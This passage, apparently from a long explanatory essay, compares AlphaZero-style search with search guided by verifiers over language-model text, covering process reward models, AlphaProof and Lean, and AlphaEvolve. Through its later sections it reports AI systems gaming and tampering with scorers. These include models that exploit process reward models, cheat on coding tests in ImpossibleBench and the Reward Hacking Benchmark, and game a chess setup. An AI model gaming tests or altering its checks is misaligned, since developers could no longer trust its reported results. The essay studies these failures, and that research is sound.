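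Some of the verifier's training labels were false, since some solutions reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues also suspect that verifiers often rely on coarse rules of thumb instead of checking the work, because a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier.

Letting the highest-ranked solutions vote on the final answer worked better than returning the top solution. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 solutions and about 30 with 3,200. Suppose one solution in 1,000 is wrong but gets a top score from the verifier. A pool of 3,200 then contains about three of these, which take the top places but lose the vote if the other 27 voters mostly agree. In a pool of 30,000 they would fill all 30 places, so the number of voters has to grow with the pool. Voting reduces the influence of single errors much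 as averaging does in AlphaZero's tree, and it fails in the same way when many errors lead to the same wrong answer.

### Scoring unfinished solutions

Best-of-n wastes effort on solutions that went wrong in the second line. To drop them early, a search needs scores for unfinished work. A process reward model is a learned verifier that scores the separate steps of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished solution. For a problem x and steps z₁ to z_T, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reward for step t as

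r_t = log q(z_t is correct | x, z₁, …, z_t),

where q is the model's estimated probability that the step is correct.

People can label the steps, but *R-PRM* (2025) describes such data as extremely scarce and costly. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) explains the alternative, which is to label steps with rollouts. The language model completes a partial solution several times, and the label is the share of completions that reach the known answer. If two out of three completions are right, the label is 0.67.

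This label resembles the target for AlphaZero's value network. It measures how often this model succeeds from this point, not whether the step is valid, and on hard problems the difference is large. Suppose a step is sound but the model solves the problem from there only 5% of the time. With eight completions, there is a 66% chance that all eight fail and the sound step gets a label of 0. A faulty step can also get credit if the model recovers from it. *R-PRM* warns that rollouts introduce bias and noise and take a lot of computation.

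### Tree search over text

In a tree search over text, a position is the problem plus the steps written so far, and a move appends the next step. The resulting position is known exactly, as in AlphaZero. But no rule forbids an invalid step, and without an answer key the search can't check whether a finished solution is right, so even finished solutions get only an estimated score.

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, applied AlphaZero's search to small language models. In most of their experiments, each move is a sentence. Nobody can list all possible sentences, so the search considers only a few sampled sentences at each position (six for GSM8K). Treating each token as a move removes this restriction but makes the tree much deeper. They trained a value network on the results of sampled solutions, along with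 an outcome reward model to score finished solutions.

Besides GSM8K, the tests included Game24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24; PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles; and chess endgames. The table gives the percentage of problems solved or games won. Sampling and tree search generated similar amounts of text.

| Task | Single answer | Sampling with a learned judge | AlphaZero-style search |
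|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.4 | 52.3 | 51.9 |
| Game24 | 12.7 | 50.6 | 63.3 |
| PrOntoQA | 48.8 | 83.2 | 99.4 |
| Chess endgames | 58.1 | 73.8 | 96.9 |

Tree search clearly did best on tasks involving long planning or structured puzzles. On school mathematics, it did no better than sampling several solutions and taking a vote weighted by the outcome reward model. Feng and colleagues were surprised by how well this simple method did when they compared methods with equal computation. In Game24, raising the number of moves per position from 6 to 50 raised the search's score from 41.6% to 74.5%, so a search that samples too few steps misses good ones, however accurate its evaluator is.

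### When stronger search does worse

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, compared searches of different strength against one process reward model. They first trained a process reward model on a public set of human step labels for GPT-4 solutions, but even best-of-n easily exploited it when it scored solutions from their own model, PaLM 2. They attribute this to differences between the two models' writing. For the comparison, they trained a new process reward model on PaLM 2 rollouts.

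Best-of-n used the process reward model only at the end. Beam search used it at every step, generating several candidates for the next step, keeping those with the highest scores and continuing from them. Lookahead search also generated up to three further steps before scoring a candidate, on the theory that a later score is more accurate. On 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, beam search did much better than best-of-n at small budgets but often did worse at budgets near 256 solutions. Lookahead search generally did worst.

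Part of the loss looked like exploitation of the process reward model. Some searches produced solutions that ended in repetitive, nearly empty steps, and others produced solutions of only one or two steps. Snell and colleagues think this explains why the strongest search did worst, and they also suggest that lookahead uses up the compute budget. Looking three steps ahead takes four times as much compute per candidate, so with the same budget the search considers a quarter as many. Under either explanation, looking further ahead only replaced one output of the process reward model with another, whereas in AlphaZero it can reach the actual result of the game.

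The effect depended on difficulty, which Snell and colleagues measured by how often PaLM 2 solved a problem unaided. On the easiest two-fifths of problems, beam search got worse as its budget grew. On the next two-fifths it consistently beat best-of-n, and on the hardest fifth no method helped much. They argue that the model often solves easy problems anyway, so more search mostly amplifies the verifier's quirks, whereas on harder problems search guides the model to answers it would otherwise rarely find.

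Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found the opposite pattern in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. They ran beam search with two 7-billion-parameter models and counted a problem as solved if any returned solution was correct. With one solution per problem, search beat plain sampling at every difficulty level, but with 32 it did worse at every level, especially on hard problems. For one of the models, search with a process reward model trailed sampling by 12 percentage points on the easiest level of MATH and by 38 points on the hardest.

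To find out why, Yu and colleagues examined failed searches. This time the verifier was a value model, which predicts the chance of a correct final answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and the problems, its scores had caused the search to discard, at some step, every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. When they trained the value model without the hardest level of MATH and tested it on that level, the search's shortfall against plain sampling grew from 24 points to 33.

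The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Yu and colleagues count a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is right, which shows how much the verifier discards during search. But a user needs one answer, and a verifier must also choose it. Snell and colleagues measured the accuracy of that final answer, so the verifier's errors also affect plain sampling. Both studies found that extra search stops helping beyond some budget.

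That budget can still be large enough to be useful. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model with a well-chosen search outscored a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH problems. The best search varied with the model, the process reward model and the difficulty, so finding it requires testing on problems with known answers.

Another approach is to score only finished solutions. According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), small language models are poor at evaluating partial solutions. A system called rStar therefore gives every unfinished solution a reward of 0 and bases the reward for a finished one on whether a second small model agrees with it.

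### DeepSeek's failed attempts

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes two approaches that failed during early development.

One approach was to train with a process reward model. DeepSeek's researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to determine whether a step is correct, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labels don't scale. They also write that a learned process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking" in training, and that retraining it takes computing power and complicates the process. They accept that such models are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but object to using one as the reward in large-scale reinforcement learning.

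The other was Monte Carlo tree search, explicitly inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero. The researchers prompted the model to mark off the steps of its reasoning so that the search could branch between them. A previously trained value model guided the search to answers. They then trained the language model and the value model on the questions and the resulting answers, and repeated the cycle.

They blame the size of the search space and the value model. The search space in chess, they write, is relatively well defined, whereas the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. When they limited how far the search could expand each position, it tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model guides every step, so the quality of the output depends on it, but training one to judge fine-grained steps is difficult. They attribute AlphaGo's success to a value model that kept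 improving, and could not reproduce that improvement with text.

The account contains no measurements, and DeepSeek cautions that its failures don't prove these methods unworkable. DeepSeek succeeded with simpler rewards. R1-Zero, the first version, received one reward when its final answer matched the known one or its code passed a set of tests, and another, with equal weight, for correct formatting. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. For ordinary conversation, where no such check exists, DeepSeek used learned reward models for R1, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar shift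 among other developers, from learned reward models to rewards based mainly on rules.

### Training against a fixed process reward model

DeepSeek offered no data for its claim about reward hacking, but Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues tested the idea directly in *Reward Under Attack* (2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the 2024 AIME problems, with the score from a fixed process reward model as its only reward. They did this with two publicly available process reward models.

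During training with Skywork, which estimates the probability of success after each step, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the model's accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. The model learned to write elaborate, faulty solutions. To measure the effect of style, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained model's solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so style accounted for 43% of the gain. Rewording ordinary solutions had lowered the scores of a larger version of Skywork by only 0.02 on average, so a test on ordinary text would probably have missed the weakness.

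With Qwen's process reward model, which looks for the first wrong step, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to answer every problem with a single error-free sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

The way step scores are combined favors short solutions. Tiwari and colleagues, using Qwen's process reward model, scored each solution by its lowest step score. If a verifier wrongly doubts one sound step in ten, a correct ten-step solution has a 65% chance of containing a doubted step, against 10% for a one-step solution. Adding up the logarithms in the formula for r_t has the same bias, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so extra steps can't raise the total. Snell and colleagues used only the last step's score, but their searches still found overly short solutions that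 scored well.

The language model in these experiments was tiny and could solve almost no AIME problems, so, like the KataGo adversary, it could gain little by doing the task as intended. The experiments show that a process reward model can give near-perfect scores to a model with almost no skill, but they don't measure how soon a strong model would start to exploit it.

### Retraining the evaluator on what search finds

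rStar-Math, which Guan and colleagues published in the same month as DeepSeek's report, kept the two components that DeepSeek had given up on. (It is a different system from rStar.) As the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes it, a small language model uses Monte Carlo tree search to write solutions in which each step combines an explanation with Python code. Running the code provides a check on each step. The solutions that the search finds then serve to retrain both the language model and the process reward model, and the improved pair searches again.

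After four such rounds, using 747,000 problems and millions of generated solutions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.0% on MATH, higher than OpenAI's o1-preview. It also solved 53.3% of the AIME problems, or eight out of 15.

These totals don't separate the effect of retraining the evaluator from the effects of a better language model or the Python checks. Feng and colleagues measured the effects of retraining the language model and the evaluator separately, though for only one round and with a weaker system. They ran tree search on the GSM8K training problems, labelled the results with the known answers, and retrained the language model, the evaluator (the value network and the outcome reward model), or both.

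| Language model | Evaluator | Accuracy of tree search on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 51.9% |
| Old | Retrained | 53.2% |
| Retrained | Old | 54.1% |
| Retrained | Retrained | 56.5% |

The round added 4.6 points in total. Retraining the evaluator alone added 1.3 points, not much more than the 0.6-point variation between repeated runs. Retraining it added 2.4 points when the language model was also new. This makes sense if an evaluator is most useful when it is trained on solutions like the ones it judges.

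Later systems keep the evaluator current or use search in training with fewer labels or less compute. PRIME (2025) derives its step rewards from outcome labels and the policy's own rollouts, so it needs no separate step labels. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds tree search into training on checkable answers. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematical benchmarks, a record for that size according to its developers, with 5.7 times fewer GPU hours. So tree search can help in training, at least with small models, despite DeepSeek's failure.

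### Search space or missing labels

DeepSeek cited both the size of the search space and the difficulty of training the value model as obstacles. The evidence suggests that both matter but cause different problems.

Errors in the evaluator, not the size of the search space, explain why more search makes results worse. If good solutions were merely hard to find, accuracy would rise slowly or level off. It fell in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment, even though extra solutions could only improve the pool, and most failures in Yu and colleagues' searches came after the model had written a promising partial solution. Go is also far too large to search fully, yet MuZero searched it well without reaching the actual end of the game, using an evaluator that kept learning from the program's own new games. Most of the verifiers here were trained only once, on a fixed batch of solutions.

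The size of the search space matters more when repairing the evaluator by retraining it on what search finds. DeepSeek retrained its value model on answers its own search had found, but still did not get the steady improvement it wanted. A larger space contains more kinds of solution for the evaluator to misjudge, and each label takes more compute because the model has to write out whole solutions to get it. The labels are also less reliable, because a correct final answer can follow from invalid steps, whereas the rules of chess define a win. AlphaZero's opponent also searches, so it punishes many bad moves long before the game ends, but nothing comparable happens to a bad step in a proof or calculation. rStar-Math's Python checks may have partly made up for this by testing steps as they appeared, though nobody has compared its method directly with DeepSeek's.

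The second inference from AlphaZero, that more search keeps helping, is false for a fixed learned verifier. With the GPT-3 models of 2021, accuracy began to fall once the search went beyond 400 solutions. With PaLM 2, the turning point depended on the difficulty of the problem, and on problems of medium difficulty beam search kept its lead up to the largest budget Snell and colleagues tried. A developer can find the turning point using problems with known answers, but it may be different for new kinds of problem.

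Results in mathematics give some support to the fourth inference, that training corrects the errors that search exploits. One round of retraining improved Feng and colleagues' results, and rStar-Math reached a high score after four rounds. But those scores are averages over ordinary test problems, and KataGo's average results were also excellent while it still misjudged rings. None of these studies trained a new model to exploit the retrained evaluator, as Tseng and colleagues did with each improved KataGo. Even unlimited retraining on final answers would not correct one kind of error, because a solution that reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning always gets a positive label.

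## AlphaProof: search with an exact proof checker

A proof checker tests every step, so it catches faulty reasoning that an answer key misses. Google DeepMind's program AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to proofs that such a checker accepts or rejects. DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024 and published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. Unlike a search over ordinary mathematical text, AlphaProof has exact rules for every move and a true result at the end.

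### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. To prove a statement, a user applies tactics, which are commands that change what remains to be proved (the goal). Suppose the goal is to show that a + b is even whenever a and b are. One tactic rewrites the assumptions as a = 2k and b = 2m, and another proposes k + m as half of a + b. The goal is now 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), which an algebra tactic can prove. If the user had proposed k − m instead, the goal would have become 2k + 2m = 2(k − m), which no tactic could prove because it is false unless m = 0.

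Lean's kernel, a small program, checks the finished proof against fixed logical rules. It accepts or rejects the proof rather than scoring it, so wording and style can't influence the result. Mistakes in tactics can't get an invalid proof accepted, because the kernel checks whatever the tactics produce. The process reward models that Tiwari and colleagues attacked gave high scores to elaborate nonsense, but the kernel would reject it at the first invalid step. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved problems, therefore treats an accepted proof as definitive rather than as evidence, and the kernel as the only component that must be trusted. However, Lean lets an author fill a gap with the word "sorry", so whoever accepts a proof must make sure that none remain.

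### AlphaProof beside AlphaZero

| | AlphaZero | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Pieces on the board | Goals still to be proved |
| Move | One of a fixed list | A tactic, from an unlimited supply |
| Network at the start | Random | A pre-trained language model |
| Opponent | A copy of itself | None |
| Terminal outcome | Result under the rules | Proof or disproof that Lean accepts |
| Source of training tasks | Self-play | Machine-translated problems and variants of them |

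There are unlimited possible tactics, so the network has to propose some for the search to try, as language models do in tree search over text. But Lean immediately rejects any invalid tactic.

Some tactics split a goal into several, all of which must be proved. In *AlphaProof Paper*, domrigby summarises a post by Julian Schrittwieser, one of the developers, explaining that the search then passes the value of the hardest part back up the tree. If the two halves of a goal have estimated chances of 90% and 20%, the search gives the whole goal a 20% chance. In chess, the opponent's best reply lowers a position's value in much the same way.

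### What replaces self-play

AlphaProof has no opponent to play against, and people have written relatively little mathematics in Lean. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the researchers trained a Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. A Nature Asia press release (2025) gives the number of formal statements as 80 million, so each problem probably had many translations. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and its network trained on every proof that Lean accepted and could then attempt harder statements.

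Unlike a self-play opponent, a library of problems does not get harder as the program improves. So for hard problems in the 2024 contest, DeepMind had AlphaProof generate variations of the problem it was working on, train on its proofs of them, and continue until it found a full solution. For a claim about all whole numbers, a variation might cover only the even ones or ask for a weaker bound. AlphaZero's network stays fixed during a match, but AlphaProof's kept learning from exact labels on tasks similar to the one it had to solve.

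A failed proof search is a less certain training label than a loss at chess, because it shows only that the program found no proof in the time it had. The network may therefore learn to undervalue a sound approach that it cannot yet complete. Trying to disprove statements helps, because a disproof is as certain as a proof. Overrating a goal wastes time but cannot lead to a false result.

### The 2024 Olympiad and after

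The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the contest's hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving its formal version. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

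Contestants work in two sessions of four and a half hours. The DeepMind systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. Google DeepMind did not report the computing power in its announcement, so it is hard to say how much of the result came from the amount of search.

The result supports the first inference from AlphaZero, that search can benefit from an imperfect evaluator. AlphaProof's network only decides which tactics to try first, so its errors can slow the search but can't make Lean accept a wrong proof. The second inference, that more search keeps helping, is also better supported here than it was with learned verifiers. A wrong proof cannot outrank a right one in Lean, however many the search tries, and a proof found on the third day is as valid as one found in the first minute. More search may still find no proof, as in combinatorics.

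Other systems have since surpassed AlphaProof's result. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two that solved, in Lean, all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of unproved conjectures about number sequences, describes a later DeepMind agent in which Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts proofs with gaps and can call AlphaProof to fill them. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that a formal proof-search agent also resolved nine of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

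### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its writer meant. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0 because there are no negative numbers. So the claim that n − 1 is always less than n, which is true in ordinary arithmetic, is false in Lean when n = 0. A worse mistake is to assume that a − b < 0 for natural numbers a and b. No a and b satisfy this assumption, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from it.

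Mistranslated problems do little harm in training, because each is still a precise statement and the network learns correct mathematics by proving or disproving it. This may be why DeepMind could train on machine translations, although its announcement does not report how often they were wrong. At the Olympiad, the translations had to keep the original meaning, so people wrote them.

Search makes a small rate of mistranslation much more serious in research. Suppose that 10 of 500 machine-translated conjectures contain an error that makes them easy, and that an agent solves nine of those ten but only 5% of the sound ones. More than a quarter of its roughly 33 solutions would then be to mistranslated conjectures. A harder search would solve the tenth as well. The agents in *OEIS Open* may prove or disprove a conjecture, so an error that makes a true conjecture false can also produce an easy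 "solution".

One safeguard is to prevent the prover from writing or changing the statement it must prove. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that turns research papers into Lean proofs. The system receives the target statements in a separate file, and it formalized seven theorems related to four Erdős problems. The proofs total about 27,000 lines, but to know what Lean has certified, a mathematician needs to read only the seven statements and the definitions they use.

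A correct statement with a correct proof can also be less of an achievement than it looks. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of Erdős Problem 397, which AI systems solved in January 2026. The problem turned out to be a question from China's 2012 Olympiad selection test.

### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve's scorers

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, searches for mathematical objects such as dense packings of spheres. A language model rewrites programs that search for these objects, a scoring program written by people rates what the programs find, and the best programs go into the next round. The scoring program contains no neural network, but it may measure something slightly different from what the people who wrote it want. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the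 system on 67 problems. By the count in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of them and matched it on 36.

In their first experiment, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a function that overlaps strongly with shifted copies of itself, and the scorer estimated the overlap by numerical integration. This method samples a function at a limited number of points, so a function that is zero at all of them appears to have no area, however large it is in between. AlphaEvolve always eventually proposed a highly irregular function that exploited the method and earned an impossibly high score. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now restrict AlphaEvolve to bounded step functions with steps of fixed size, an approach that had worked on similar problems.

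Another problem was to find how few triangles a graph (a network of points and links) can contain, given its number of links. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs. The scorer plotted each graph as a point by its density of links and triangles, joined the points with straight lines, and gave higher scores for a smaller area underneath. The true minimum is a curve that bulges upward in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it, through combinations of densities that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much area as possible, and it scored better than the proven optimum. The researchers then replaced the straight lines with boundaries that a theorem guarantees, and the search converged on the right curve.

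Both exploits were easy to recognize because their scores exceeded limits that mathematicians had already proved. On an open question without such a limit, an exploit that beats the record by 1% would look like a discovery. An odd result can also be genuine. AlphaEvolve's answer to a problem about the roots of polynomials contradicted what Georgiev and colleagues expected, but they found that they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions.

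Even an exact calculation can be a poor proxy. AlphaEvolve worked on an open question about how the sizes of certain sets grow without limit, and its examples seemed to beat the known growth rate slightly. The arithmetic was right, but the researchers concluded that the gain appeared because the tested sets were too small, and that it would vanish at larger sizes.

These loopholes were much easier to repair than KataGo's blind spot for rings, because a person can read a scoring program, see why it fails and rewrite the faulty lines. But the search does not make these repairs. According to *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics remains the mathematician's job. This qualifies the fourth inference, that training corrects the errors search exploits. Lean's exact verdicts correct AlphaProof's network,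 but training on them would never reveal that a statement is a mistranslation, because Lean accepts any valid proof of the mistranslated statement.

### Proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematicians and many AI systems write proofs in ordinary language. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 of 42 points at that year's Olympiad with such proofs. Training a model to write them requires a way to judge them, and Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to do this. Ten months earlier, DeepSeek had rejected learned process reward models for training. The new model judged whole proofs, and the researchers retrained it as they went.

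Experts first scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier learned to write a critique and predict the score s, with a reward of 1 − |s′ − s| for a prediction s′. However, a verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score while inventing the flaws. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the criticisms were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by its rating. The average quality of the critiques, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

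The proof-writing model then trained with the verifier as its reward model. It also graded its own proofs and earned more reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it. As it improved, its new proofs became training data for the verifier. To label them, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each proof and kept the criticisms that most meta-verifier runs confirmed. This replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds, and they report that in spot checks the labels agreed well with expert judgement.

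For contest problems, the system kept a pool of candidate proofs, ran 64 critiques of each and rewrote the best. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 critiques or after 16 rounds. Human experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems and scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90.

This is better evidence for the fourth inference than anything in the earlier work on learned verifiers. The policy trained hard against a learned judge, the researchers kept correcting the judge, and independent markers confirmed the results. But all 64 critiques come from one model, so they can all miss the same flaw, as the members of an ensemble can. The search also produces up to 512 rewritten proofs a round, about 8,200 in all, so even a rare kind of flaw that the verifier misses has many chances to appear. Nobody has trained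 an opponent to find this verifier's weaknesses, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

AI systems have since produced so much mathematics that the choice of how to judge it has become a practical matter. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, each with a proof in Lean. On 6 October 2026, the company released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Many of the proofs, but not all, have Lean versions so far, and OpenAI promises to add more. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI says some of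 the unformalized ones could contain issues.

Even if a judge has a low error rate, a sizable share of the results it accepts can be wrong. Suppose, with invented rates, that a model truly solves 8% of 4,000 problems and a fallible judge accepts 1% of its failed attempts. That yields 320 real results and about 37 false ones, so about one accepted result in ten is wrong. With Lean and sound statements, no accepted result would be false. The real rates will remain unknown until mathematicians have read the unformalized papers or Lean has checked them.

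### How much can be checked this way

The optimistic case is strongest in mathematics. Some open problems require an object that a short program can test, and *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) builds a benchmark from them. *FrontierMath Erdős* points out that the vast majority require a general proof, which Lean can check if it is formalized. Formalizing proofs is also getting easier. In 2025, AlphaProof could formalize a proof about one kind of geometric set in three dimensions but not in four. The four-dimensional argument involved more advanced mathematics, and Georgiev and colleagues had to check it by hand. A year later, OpenAI's model was formalizing its own research results.

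Outside mathematics, the best candidates for exact checking are programs whose task has a precise description. Even a precise description can be incomplete. If a sorting program is required only to produce output in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement. A complete description would also require the output to contain exactly the items that went in. Most software has no such description, so developers rely on tests, which cover a few cases and which an AI agent with enough access can alter.

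Nobody can write a formal statement of what makes a letter, a summary, a business plan or medical advice good. Parts of such work can be checked, such as the arithmetic in the plan or the drug interactions in the advice, and AI systems could help people write specifications, which would widen the range of checkable work. But each new specification may not match what its author meant, and a strong search will find the difference. On present evidence, exact checking could eventually cover most of mathematics, a minority of programming, and very little of what people ask chatbots to do.

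## Agents that can reach the scorer

AlphaEvolve found loopholes in its scoring programs but could not rewrite them, and KataGo can only place a stone or pass. Developers now run language models as agents, which work on a task over many steps by typing commands, editing files and running programs. If the program that scores an agent's work is on the same computer, the agent may be able to read or change it.

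### Why Breakout has no way out

Chess has a closed action space, since no legal move changes how the winner is decided. One writer on AI alignment explained the benefit with Breakout, the Atari game in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out rows of bricks. An agent trained to get the highest score learns clever tricks and plays very well, although the score is only a rough measure of good play. For instance, it aims for the farther bricks first because they are worth more points, even if a person would rather it finished the round quickly. The agent escapes Goodhart's law because it can only move the paddle. Unless the code has a bug, no amount of training takes it to a state where the score is badly wrong.

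A closed action space does not by itself prevent reward hacking. OpenAI trained an agent on the score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and the agent learned to keep circling through the same three power-ups, crashing and on fire, without finishing the race. It could only steer the boat and had no way to alter the score, but the score didn't measure what the researchers wanted.

In an online discussion of MuZero, one participant argued that calling a system "reinforcement learning" reveals little about its risk, and that it is better to ask how much freedom the optimizer has. MuZero finds moves that nobody predicted, but the game's structure confines it, so we can be confident that it will not develop plans about anything outside the game. Another participant objected that this confidence would not extend to a system that could learn an open-ended model of the world and of itself. The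 first largely agreed, and added that methods like MuZero's would be more worrying than current RLHF in an open environment because they explore more widely.

Even in a game, the boundary between the agent and the scorer depends on how well the software is written. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that the score of a board game "must be computed somewhere", and that reinforcement learning agents had already used glitches to win video games.

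### Wrong scores and altered scores

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, a DeepMind paper, put the assumption behind games into mathematics. In the standard theory of reinforcement learning, the reward that an agent observes is always the true one. Kumar and colleagues add a corruption function c, so that the agent observes

D̃ = c(S, K, D),

where D is the true feedback, K is what the agent asked about and S is the state of the world after the agent has acted. In chess, c returns D unchanged in every state that the legal moves can reach. Outside games, S includes the computer that stores the feedback and the person who gives it, and the agent's actions can affect both.

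Their example is a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If it gets the user addicted to games, the user's wishes become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings go up. Every rating is sincere, but the user would not have endorsed the change beforehand. To study such cases, Kumar and colleagues built a simulated world that stores the reward as the distance between two blocks. The agent is supposed to collect apples, but it can also push the blocks.

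*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming from reward tampering. In gaming, the scorer wrongly gives a high score to bad behavior, as in the boat race. In tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the score. Improving the reward model can in principle solve gaming, but it doesn't prevent tampering, which bypasses or changes the model. An agent can also tamper with a learned scorer indirectly by influencing the feedback that trains it, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls feedback tampering.

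Even in chess, a language model can do much more than make legal moves if it plays by typing commands into a computer that also keeps the record of the game. The safety organisation Palisade Research reported in 2025 that reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, sometimes gamed a chess setup instead of playing properly. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) class that setup as a toy setting in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. Evidence from software work is closer to the work agents do in practice.

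### Software graded by tests

Software tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. An agent can game these tests as well as tamper with them, because an expected result may be wrong.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models cheat when the tests are wrong. The researchers altered the tests of existing coding problems to contradict the written description, and told the models to follow the description. An honest model would fail every task, so any pass counts as cheating. When a single expected result was wrong, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks taken from real software projects but only 2.9% of those that required a single function. These tasks had no honest solution, so the rates do not show how often GPT-5 cheated in ordinary work.

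*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested thirteen models on tasks that could be solved honestly but also offered shortcuts, such as answers left in a nearby file. The share of runs in which a model took a shortcut ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On harder versions of the same tasks, with the same shortcuts available, the rate rose for all thirteen models. It went from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5, though the increase for Sonnet 4.5 is not statistically significant on its own.

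Zhong and colleagues found the reverse in ImpossibleBench, where models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. The two results are compatible if models cheat when cheating is easy relative to honest work. Thaman's harder tasks took about twice as many steps to solve honestly, while the shortcuts stayed the same. In ImpossibleBench, honest work never succeeds, so a harder task only makes cheating more difficult.

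Selection by test results makes this worse. Suppose, with invented rates, that an agent solves an easy task honestly in 90% of attempts and passes by cheating in 2%. About one pass in 46 is a cheat. On a hard task, where it succeeds honestly in only 3% of attempts and still cheats in 2%, two passes in five are cheats. On a task beyond its ability, all of them are. A developer who trains on the passes will reinforce cheating in these proportions, most strongly on the tasks where the model most needs to improve. AlphaZero's training has no equivalent problem, because a win is real however strong the opponent is.

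R1-Zero had the highest rate even though DeepSeek trained it on answer keys and tests, not on a learned reward model. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but had much less reinforcement learning, took shortcuts in only 0.6% of Thaman's runs. The two models differ in all their training after the base model, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found the same pattern in four pairs of open models. In each pair, the model with more reinforcement learning on reasoning gamed its tasks 32% to 170% more often. The average increase was 301% in coding tasks and 43% in the others. Rewards that a program can check may avoid the errors of a learned scorer but still teach a model to look for weaknesses in how its work is checked.

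### A measurement that depends on cheating

METR, a research organisation, measures AI agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person would need to do the work. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup (METR, 2026). METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids.

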